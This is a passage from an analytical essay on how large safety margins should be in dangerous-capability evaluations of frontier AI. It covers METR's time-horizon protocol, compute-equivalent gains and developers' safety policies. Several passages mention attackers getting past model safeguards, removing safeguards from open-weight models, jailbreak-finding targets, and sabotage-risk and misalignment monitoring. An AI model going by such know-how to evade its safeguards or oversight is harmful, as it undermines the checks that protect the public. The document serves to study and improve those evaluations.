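The test understates what the group can do if g × c is greater than 1, and overstates it if g × c is less than 1. Suppose testers measure a success rate of 20%. Attackers with a better scaffold get three times as much out of the model, and half of their successes work in practice, so their real success rate is 30%. Novices get half as much as the testers, and only a fifth of their successes work in practice, which gives them 2%. The same test understates the attackers' success by a third and overstates the novices' tenfold. (These numbers are invented, and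 the formula leaves out cases in which users rescue a failed attempt with their own knowledge.)

Overestimating what a million users can do doesn't offset underestimating what a few attackers can do, because a safety decision depends mainly on the people most likely to cause serious harm.

### Which threats the argument fits

The argument that evaluators underestimate users applies best to skilled, persistent users who can check their results. Computer intrusion is the clearest example because attackers can build their own scaffold, pay for longer runs than the tester did, discard the model's false claims and move on to another target when an attempt fails. Safeguards and defenders still reduce what attackers achieve, but the 2025 campaign shows that a capable group can sometimes get past both.

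Open weights make the argument stronger. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models more easily and use these models without monitoring. As methods improve, skilled users may therefore get closer to the most the model can do. They still face practical obstacles, because downloading a model doesn't give them a laboratory or the skill to work in one.

The argument that evaluators underestimate users is weakest for novices who need a physical result, can't judge the advice they get, and lose time and materials with each mistake. A model's high score on written questions probably overstates what these novices could do with it, at least for the models of mid-2025. Developers shouldn't count on this gap lasting, since better advice and easier interfaces could both narrow it.

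Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can use AI more effectively than novices because they know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Their trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, so developers worried about skilled biologists can't take reassurance from its result.

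## How large should a safety margin be?

The right size for a safety margin depends mostly on how hard the testers have already worked and how long their result has to stay valid. METR proposed a scale in 2024 based on the length of the tasks a model can do. On that scale, the evidence so far supports an allowance for later elicitation of from almost nothing to about sevenfold. A developer also needs room for measurement error and for the possibility that it has misjudged the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

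### The margin rule

A developer that keeps a margin treats a model as over the threshold when

M + E + U ≥ D.

M is the capability that testers measured, and D is the level thought dangerous. E allows for what people will get out of the model later, and U allows for measurement error. The rule needs E because a test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which one developer accepts this.

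Barnes distinguished two kinds of buffer in her 2024 conversation with Filan. One is for scaling, because a developer wants to know whether a much larger training run could produce a dangerous model before committing money to it. The other is for further work on the same model, since people may later discover that it can do something new. E covers only the second kind, so a developer deciding whether to start a larger run has to add another term for the first.

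Both kinds need a scale with even steps. Suppose better prompting raises a weak model's score from 10% to 20%, and the extra tasks take a person five minutes each. A strong model's next ten points might consist of month-long projects, so the developer couldn't use the same ten-point allowance for it. Barnes thought the lack of a good scale was the biggest obstacle to measuring buffers. With one, evaluators could plot capability against training compute, elicitation effort or time, and estimate how far it would rise.

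Evaluators can also build a margin into the test itself, which doesn't require such a scale. Barnes suggested giving the model hints, breaking the task into parts, or allowing an absurd amount of inference compute. The developer then acts when the model passes this easier version. ARC did something similar when it corrected GPT-4's mistakes by hand. However, nobody knows how large the margin is until a later model passes without help.

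Another option is a lower pass mark. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggest reducing the success rate at which a task counts as passed, or the number of tasks a model has to pass. The curve that METR fits to its time-horizon results shows how much margin this adds. On that curve, a model succeeds 10% of the time on a task that is

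9^(1/β)

times as long as its 50% horizon, where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the factor is nine, so a developer using a 10% pass mark on an eight-hour task would act when the model's horizon reached 53 minutes. If β is 2, the factor is only three and the developer would act at 2 hours 40 minutes. The same pass mark can therefore give very different margins.

### METR's example protocol

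In March 2024 METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm on its own. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, and tasks at each level take about four times as long as those at the level before. The last column of the table gives METR's made-up results for one agent.

| Level | Time for a person | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
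| 0 | 1 to 4 minutes | Very quick research or coding | 100% |
| 1 | 4 to 15 minutes | Fix a small bug | 94% |
| 2 | 15 to 60 minutes | Repair a faulty server | 80% |
| 3 | 1 to 4 hours | Make a phishing site with a plausible domain, login page and email | 50% |
| 4 | 4 to 16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 10% |
| 5 | 16 to 64 hours | Find possible duplicates in payment data across currencies and time zones | 0% |
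| 6 | 64 to 256 hours | Find a flaw in a network and write a worm to exploit it | 0% |

The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the seven averages to get a score, L. For this agent L is 3.34. The score converts to a horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60.

An agent that completed every task on levels 0 to 2 and none above would score 3. Its horizon would be 64 minutes, the top of level 2. The agent in the table has a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Because L is a logarithm, adding one to it multiplies the horizon by four, and adding a half doubles it.

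The developer then adjusts the score for whatever might raise it after the test, such as further scaling or months of elicitation, and compares the result with its thresholds. METR didn't set the size of this adjustment, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 8 hours, which corresponds to an L of 4.45.

| Allowance for elicitation | Allowance for error | Adjusted L | Adjusted horizon | Over the threshold? |
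|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.34 | 1.7 hours | No |
| Half a level | Half a level | 4.34 | 6.8 hours | No |
| One level | Half a level | 4.84 | 13.7 hours | Yes |

All three rows use the same measurement, but whether the developer needs stronger safeguards depends on half a level of elicitation that nobody has observed.

Existing results give some idea of a realistic allowance. METR (2024) gained 8 percentage points from its own work on GPT-4, and an equal rise in average success across the seven levels would add 0.56 to L. In AISI's cyber tests, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million made horizons six or seven times as long, a larger gain of about 1.3 to 1.4 levels. A tester who had stopped at the lower limit would need an allowance of that size, while one who had already used the higher limit might need much less. METR found no clear gain from replacing its own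 scaffolds with Claude Code or Codex, which suggests that this change needs almost no allowance.

METR recommends using a confidence interval to account for measurement error. If a developer wants to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold and the interval includes the threshold, it should either treat the model as above the threshold or rerun all the tasks, correcting for the fact that it may stop rerunning them when it likes the result. METR thought requiring 99% confidence was hardly worthwhile, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place.

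METR was willing to defend only one cautious bound. It thought that if the measured horizon was below an hour, even a model trained with up to four times as much compute was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The agent in the example had a horizon of 1.7 hours, so this bound doesn't apply to it.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in the scale. The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a model, and METR had not confirmed by experiment that the score rises smoothly with compute or elicitation. It also had only one or two tasks in the top two levels. A bad test can also be hard to detect from the score alone. Another of METR's invented agents does 20% of the month-long tasks but fails 30% of those that take a person several minutes. Its horizon is 2.8 hours, but METR would assume that figure was misleading. Adding half a level wouldn't help,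 because the evaluator first has to find out why the agent fails such easy tasks.

An average over all attempts also suits some dangers better than others. METR's tasks were mostly routine, and a model would have to do them reliably to gather resources. An agent that succeeded 10% of the time could hardly complete a plan that required dozens of these tasks in a row. For a task such as building a biological weapon, where one success in many attempts might be enough, METR would have preferred to give the agent perhaps ten times the budget and let the agent decide how to use it.

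### Compute-equivalent gain

Early discussions of margins often used training compute as the unit. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a technique is the increase in training compute that would improve a model by the same amount. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is

C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues estimated this gain for a range of techniques by reusing results from other papers. Toolformer, a small model that its developers had taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tool use was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute.

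| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times |
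| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Better selection among thousands of candidate programs | About 6 on a coding benchmark | Less than twice |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had gains above 20. Where a technique required fine-tuning, this typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Many organisations that could not afford to train GPT-4 could therefore afford to improve it.

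By these figures, one good technique could use up a buffer of four or six times *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), at least on the benchmark where the technique helped most. But the buffer doesn't have to cover techniques that the testers have already used. If the best combination of techniques at the time of the test was worth a factor of 50 and testers achieved all of it, and the best combination a year later is worth 200, the buffer only has to cover a factor of four.

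The estimates are also very rough. Researchers tend to publish benchmarks on which their technique does well, and a large gain may only mean that extra training compute does little for that task. Some of the larger models used for comparison were undertrained for their size, which probably inflated the figure for step-by-step reasoning. Better-matched models gave much lower estimates. For one mathematics benchmark, a simple extrapolation gave a 1.2-million-fold gain, which Davidson and colleagues didn't believe. They also suspected that gains from several techniques don't simply multiply.

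*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up by Lifland, Becker and Campos for the AI risk assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly the total grows. They adjusted each gain to an imagined average task, then discounted techniques that overlap. For instance, solved examples alone counted as a gain of 26 and step-by-step reasoning as a gain of 3. They took the square root of the 3 before multiplying, so the combined gain was 45 instead of 78.

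Lifland and colleagues' total grew about tenfold a year. At that rate, newly discovered techniques would use up a fourfold buffer in about seven months and a sixfold one in about nine. These periods are only illustrative, because Lifland and colleagues called much of their work guesswork and mainly concluded that the data were insufficient.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and made a similar comparison between two Claude models. It estimated that reasoning gave a gain of around tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute. For the Claude models, about half the gain came from letting the model think longer. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed almost no improvement.

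If the central estimate is right, a fourfold or sixfold buffer on GPT-4o would have been too small to cover o1. A developer that retests each new model doesn't need the old model's buffer to cover the new one. But someone who had stolen GPT-4o's weights could in principle have done the same training without any retest.

A margin in compute also has to be converted into levels on METR's scale before a developer can use it. Each level is a fourfold increase in horizon, but a fourfold increase in compute doesn't necessarily raise the horizon by one level. Someone has to measure how much the horizon rises with compute, and the amount may differ between kinds of task.

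### When the danger level is a guess

The worked example treats 8 hours as a known danger level. In practice, a developer has to guess how much ability a model would need to cause a catastrophe and how well the world would respond. This uncertainty calls for a larger margin.

Suppose later elicitation adds half a level on average, and that all the uncertainties follow bell curves. The margin that keeps the chance of an underestimate at a chosen value is then

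0.5 + z × √(σ_E² + σ_U² + σ_D²).

The three σ terms are the standard deviations of the later gain, the measurement error and the danger level. z is 1.64 for a 5% chance, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. The standard deviations used in the table are invented. They are 0.5 for the later gain, 0.25 for the measurement error, and either 0 (a known danger level) or 0.5 for the danger level. The times in brackets are the longest measured horizons that would count as safe if the best guess at the danger level were 8 hours.

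| Accepted chance that the model is really over the danger level | Danger level known | Danger level uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Factor of 7 (67 minutes) | Factor of 11 (44 minutes) |
| 1% | Factor of 12 (40 minutes) | Factor of 22 (21 minutes) |
| 0.1% | Factor of 22 (22 minutes) | Factor of 50 (10 minutes) |

The bottom right-hand figure would rule out almost any useful model, so a developer who wants very high confidence also has to reduce the uncertainty, for instance by studying how an attack would work. If later gains have a heavier tail than a bell curve, even these margins are too small.

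But a model over the danger level won't necessarily cause a catastrophe. METR used a risk below 0.1% from the next few increases in scale as an example of a tolerance, without endorsing it. If a model over the danger level had a one-in-50 chance of leading to catastrophe, accepting a 5% chance that the model is over it would put the risk at that limit.

### Early-warning tasks

Barnes told Filan about two ways to set the trigger for action. A developer can define the dangerous ability and set the trigger somewhere below it. Or it can pick the hardest task it is confident a model will manage before becoming dangerous, and act when a model does that task. The second method avoids testing for the dangerous ability itself, which may take weeks of work and rare expertise. As evaluators learn to build harder tasks, they can move the trigger closer to the dangerous ability.

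A safety margin based on an early-warning ability assumes that this ability will appear early enough before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that nobody can robustly justify this assumption, because no method exists for predicting how much more compute a model needs to get from the early-warning ability to the dangerous one, or whether it needs any more at all. Both abilities might depend on the same skill and appear together. A model might also develop the dangerous ability in a way that doesn't require the early-warning one.

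Some assumptions about the order in which models gain abilities are safer than others. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but models would have crossed a warning threshold set at basic programming years ago. A task closer to the dangerous ability is more informative but leaves less time to respond.

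The developer also has to test often enough to see the warning. If the early-warning ability appears at some level of compute and the dangerous one at three times that level, a developer that tests after every fourfold increase can miss the warning, while one that tests after every doubling will catch it. METR aimed for an evaluation that would take a month and cost a few million dollars at most, and estimated that ten a year would cost about $20 million.

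Barnes also wanted a clear test for the dangerous ability itself. She said a warning that comes only after a model has the ability can still be useful, because the worst consequences may not follow immediately.

In later evaluations METR used a margin based on time, as in its six-month projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the horizon doubled every four months, six months would multiply it by 2.8. Such a margin mainly covers the developer's next models, with some room for better use of the current one, but it doesn't cover a sudden break in the trend. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR likewise describes the GPT-5 evaluation as applying to near-future models, and expects the approach to need considerable work as models improve.

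### False alarms and the objection to buffers

A large margin means adding safeguards to models that don't need them. AISI once estimated that the horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer with an eightfold margin would act about 14 months before its models' measured horizon reached the danger level. During that time it might have to restrict useful products or delay a training run while its competitors carried on.

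How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the developer responds. METR suggested that the right response to an alarm would often be to pause and build a more thorough evaluation, because expensive safeguards might address a risk that wasn't there. This reduces the harm from a false alarm, so the developer can use a wider margin. But a company under pressure to release could design the new evaluation to give the result it wants, so METR wanted independent experts to examine any replacement.

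Critics object that a buffer only moves the moment of decision. Some line will always separate models that need stronger safeguards from models that don't, and a developer will at some point have a model just below it. One critic, in an online discussion, imagined researchers who think there is a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase in compute will carry their model over the line. They can't use the buffer to decide whether 10% is low enough to go ahead. The critic would prefer that the developer install the stronger safeguards before training a model that might need them.

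The objection is right that someone still has to make the decision, but a buffer means they make it at a lower level of capability. A mistake at the danger level means a dangerous model with weak safeguards, whereas a mistake at a buffered line usually means a model that is still some way below the danger level. A buffer also gives the critic some of what they want, as long as the developer has to install the stronger safeguards once a model crosses the line, before training anything larger.

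The answer for the 10% depends on how the burden of early safeguards compares with the loss they would prevent. If the loss is 100 times the burden, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of needing them is above 1%. Another participant in the discussion replied that missing a dangerous ability was an engineering problem, and that more sensitive tests could make the chance of it almost as small as anyone liked. But more sensitive tests also produce more false alarms, and nobody can make a test sensitive to a technique that doesn't exist yet.

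### Elicitation budgets and forecast checks

In 2023, Barnes proposed a fixed elicitation budget for auditors. This would make tests comparable and stop a developer from passing a model that nobody had tried hard to improve. But as tools get better, the same budget might elicit much more capability a year later, which would make the original result out of date.

The budget is more useful if evaluators also record how the score rises with effort. Suppose L is 3.1 after one week of work and 3.4 after ten weeks, so a tenfold increase in effort adds 0.3. If outsiders are likely to put in 100 times as much effort as the testers did in those ten weeks, the same trend would add another 0.6. METR hoped to measure relationships of this kind, which would give a developer a reasoned value for E, but only for more of the same kind of effort.

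If a developer's team fails to get much more out of a model in a month, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The exceptions are cases where the team missed a simple trick or where later progress with agents makes the gains easy.

Barnes also proposed that developers argue that their models would stay below the threshold even after outsiders had improved the tools. Evaluators would check these forecasts later, and a developer that had underestimated progress might have to run evaluations more often. This penalty is sensible because each forecast would cover a shorter period, leaving less time for surprises. In its 2024 guidelines, METR similarly asked evaluators to declare their safety margin sufficient, and suggested comparing projected performance with what agents actually achieved.

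Such checks will take a long time to show that a margin is reliable. If a developer claims its margins fail 5% of the time but they really fail 20%, it still has a 33% chance of passing five checks in a row. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no track record of accurate forecasts, and that there may not be many more generations of models before one is dangerous.

The checks also depend on someone going back to the old model. Most users move on when a better one appears, so a year without reported surprises might only mean that nobody looked. Evaluators would have to keep access to each model after its release and budget for retesting it with the best methods then available.

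## What do developers' policies and the EU code require?

Anthropic's policy once included a numerical safety margin, but the company dropped it in 2024. The EU's code of practice requires developers to keep a margin that allows for *under-elicitation* (when tests fail to bring out everything a model can do), but it lets them choose the size. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both added safeguards before anyone had proved that a model crossed a threshold.

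### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three numbers from the 2023 version: a sixfold buffer, 1% of compute for elicitation, and a full round of tests every three months. The buffer accounted for larger training runs, while the 1% set a minimum effort for getting more out of the model Anthropic already had. If the 1% referred to training compute, it would have been enough for most of the fine-tuning techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined.

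Anthropic soon had trouble keeping to these rules. Its page of policy updates lists the lapses it disclosed in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step, which early users of GPT-3 had discovered four years before. In one field, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic had no technique that could predict a buffer with confidence. The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

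That month Anthropic replaced all three numbers, and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. The table compares the first version, the 2024 revision and version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| | 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Sixfold buffer | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold, with informal estimates of future gains | No number |
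| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Match the effort expected from potential adversaries | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
| Interval | Three months | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of post-training enhancements | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable models |

Anthropic explained that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. It dropped the buffer because evaluation science wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

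The first reason is plausible, since METR thought good elicitation could take a month. But a longer interval gives people more time to find better techniques, so the margin should be larger. Lifland and colleagues' rough rate of improvement for post-training techniques is tenfold a year, which works out to 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. Anthropic doubled the interval and removed the fixed buffer in the same revision.

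The new elicitation standard, a duty to match adversaries, was arguably better than the old budget of 1% because it adjusts to who the adversaries are. A 1% budget may be far more than a lone amateur could spend, or far less than a state could. But an outsider can check a percentage more easily than a judgement about adversaries.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic also began separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if only the careful developers paused, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delaying a "highly capable" model in some circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. One participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the earlier policy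 had read as an unconditional commitment, so making it depend on competitors was a massive change.

Version 3.4 no longer includes any of the three numbers from 2023 as a testing requirement, or the fourfold trigger from 2024. Most of the remaining numbers are deadlines for reports. For instance, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. The main numerical threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and it has no stated margin.

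The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. Outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

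One of Anthropic's plans addresses users' advantage in numbers. For models that could automate AI research, the company wants its internal testers to become better at finding *jailbreaks* (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This gives the company a group of outsiders to measure itself against, though those participants are only a small part of the public. The target covers only safeguards, and the policy sets no similar target for eliciting capabilities.

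### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned "early warning" tests that would leave an adequate buffer before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, the framework's term for a capability threshold. The framework didn't quantify that buffer.

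Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels below some of these thresholds. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, a model that reaches one of these levels triggers a proportionate round of assessment and safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) states that it applies safeguards before models reach the critical thresholds, as part of its normal development process.

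The margin here is the distance between the two lines. As Barnett and Thiergart argued about early-warning tasks, nobody knows how much a model has to improve to get from one to the other. Poor elicitation could also cause testers to miss that a model has crossed both.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the framework's two thresholds. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could create unprecedented ones.

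Fortune (2025) reported that the update loosened OpenAI's rules on release. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but it would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. Under the new rules, underestimating a model's capability can lead OpenAI to release it with safeguards that are too weak.

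*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for including little about the tests or how sure OpenAI must be of its conclusions. Readers have to look for the tests in the system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a common element of twelve developers' policies. But METR describes the policies' statements on this as intentions to avoid underestimating a model, so outsiders can't tell from them how much elicitation work is enough.

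### The EU code

The European Commission released its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Following it doesn't prove compliance. The Commission could begin enforcing the duties it covers on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

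The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to divide most risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Developers then have to judge whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin included, and the margin must take account of uncertainties such as:

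- improvements in capability after the assessment;
- under-elicitation, and the past accuracy of similar assessments;
- people getting around the safeguards.

This is the clearest official acceptance of the argument for a margin. The first two items roughly match the margin rule's allowances for later gains and for error, and the third adds a danger that the rule leaves out. The reference to past accuracy also gives developers a reason to record and check their forecasts, as Barnes proposed.

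But the code doesn't set a size for the margin or a method for calculating it, so two developers could choose very different margins for the same model. Each would have to justify its choice in a report to the Commission's AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Developers must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. At a minimum, the methods must match what the relevant misusers could get out of the model and how the developer expects people to use it, including equivalent tools and scaffolding. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, and a developer whose customers have a better harness couldn't rely on a score like that.

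Matching misusers is harder, because the developer writes the scenarios that determine who they are. The code describes non-state attackers who might steal a model's weights as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it has no similar description for elicitation. If a developer applied this description to misusers and took "several months" to mean four, the misusers would have about 850 working days between them. A team of five testers with 20 business days has 100. The testers would need large advantages, such as a helpful-only model and fine-tuning, to make up the difference.

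Under the code, those 20 business days are appropriate for most tests, and they are much longer than the single week SecureBio had with GPT-5.5. Test teams should also get enough computation for long and repeated runs, enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the score, and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

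Developers must update their report when they have reason to think its conclusion no longer holds. Such reasons include further post-training, new tools, more inference compute and better test methods. If the developer causes the change, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. This rule suits GPT-4's history, because the model seems to have gained more from OpenAI's training than from users' discoveries.

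When outsiders cause the change, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after finding out to update its report. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month. Older models don't need these regular updates, but the developer must still respond to new evidence about them.

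Under the code, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and normally has to give the AI Office its report by the time it releases the model. The office can therefore question the safety margin, but the developer doesn't need the office's approval in advance.

### Outside assessments

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether a developer shows that its elicitation matches that of threat actors. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close many of the gaps without solving new scientific problems.

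The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its document promises. SaferAI also compared AI companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A developer can hardly work out how large a safety margin it needs without deciding how much risk it accepts. Most companies also used vague phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, and it was often unclear who had the final say. California's frontier AI law may make this worse, because it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and a company could reduce its exposure by promising less.

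The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the EU code's elicitation requirements. At least one developer reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests and results across five attempts in some of its weapons-related tests. Such a comparison shows which techniques a developer used, but it is harder for outsiders to judge whether the developer used them well.

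In 2025, one critic argued that the companies' published test reports mostly failed to explain why the results showed that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI concluded, without explaining why, that the model was still below the High level. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Readers can't tell how much safety margin remains unless the developer discloses what score would have changed its conclusion.

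The same critic collected signs of weak elicitation. On part of METR's RE-Bench, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on an AI research test when it allowed one attempt, and later about 0.72 when it counted several. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how large the gap usually is. But in the first, an outside evaluator got more than twice the developer's score, so companies can't assume that their own tests show close to the most a model can do.

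Evaluators can sometimes improve elicitation with existing techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a checklist that covers finding and fixing severe failures, giving the model suitable tools and working through known prompting methods. It also runs experiments that use elicitation to model different threat actors. A developer could adopt both practices to give the EU code's matching requirement a more definite meaning.

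### Acting before the proof is in

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Such a precaution moves the burden of proof. Suppose a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 20 hours. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Because that interval includes 20 hours, the tests don't prove that the model is over or under the line. The developer must therefore add safeguards if its policy requires them until the model is proven to be under the line, but not if the policy requires them only once the model is proven to be over it.

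The two rules also give developers different incentives for testing. A developer benefits from a weak test when someone has to prove danger, because the test leaves the question unresolved. If the developer has to prove safety, a weak test costs it money, so it has a reason to pay for a better one. Anthropic's 2024 revision moved toward the second rule by requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

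As models improve, it becomes harder to show that they are below a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

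OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra in August 2026. Its framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out this level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes strengthening safeguards across the whole training process. OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level on 1 September.

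The warning in this case was right, and it gave OpenAI a few weeks to act before the formal decision. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new form of monitoring, which uses about 20% more compute, for its most capable training runs. OpenAI took these steps partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, so caution about Astra doesn't account for all of the delay and extra compute.

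OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as the model reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels, most of which dated from 2023. A margin should give a developer time to prepare safeguards, but that time is less useful if the developer uses it to decide what the threshold requires.

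A precautionary label also doesn't settle which safeguards a developer must apply. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, and it gave that rating as a precaution. Fortune (2026) describes safety experts' claim that OpenAI then failed to add the protections against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. OpenAI was therefore willing to apply the High rating while uncertain about the model's cybersecurity capability, but wanted a demonstration of long-term independent operation before treating the protections as required.

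A more basic limit is that a precautionary rule covers unconfirmed risks only if someone suspects them. A critic of the first scaling policies similarly objected that they applied only to risks the company noticed. OpenAI became cautious about Astra because the model did well in early tests. But if testers lack the right scaffold and a model scores 5%, nobody will write that they cannot rule out the highest level. So the developer still needs an allowance for techniques it hasn't tried.

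### Correcting a mistake after release

A developer that keeps control of its model can also correct an underestimate later. The EU code lists several ways to do this. One is to open the model only to vetted users at first and expand the group as the developer learns how they use it.

Suppose one user in 100,000 would find a dangerous method within a month. A group of 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of finding it in that time, a group of 100,000 has a 63% chance, and a group of 10 million would find it about 100 times. A developer that expands access tenfold each month will probably see the first discovery while about 100,000 people have the model. This assumes that early users are as inventive as later ones and that the developer notices what they find. With Astra, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, which keeps those capabilities from most attackers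 but leaves fewer people looking for unexpected methods.

Developers find out what users get a model to do by monitoring its use after release. The code suggests bug bounties, public leaderboards, and searches of software repositories, forums and known malware for patterns of use. It also requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These requirements partly address the problem that nobody goes back to test a model once a better one is out, although the code doesn't provide funding for the work.

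If a new tool appears, the developer can repeat its tests, then add safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or withdraw it. These steps can prevent further misuse, but they can't undo what people have already done with the model's output. For example, an attacker who has a working exploit doesn't need the model again. The steps therefore work best against harms that require repeated use of the model, and a developer worried about a single irreversible act needs most of its safety margin in place before release.

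### Once the weights are public

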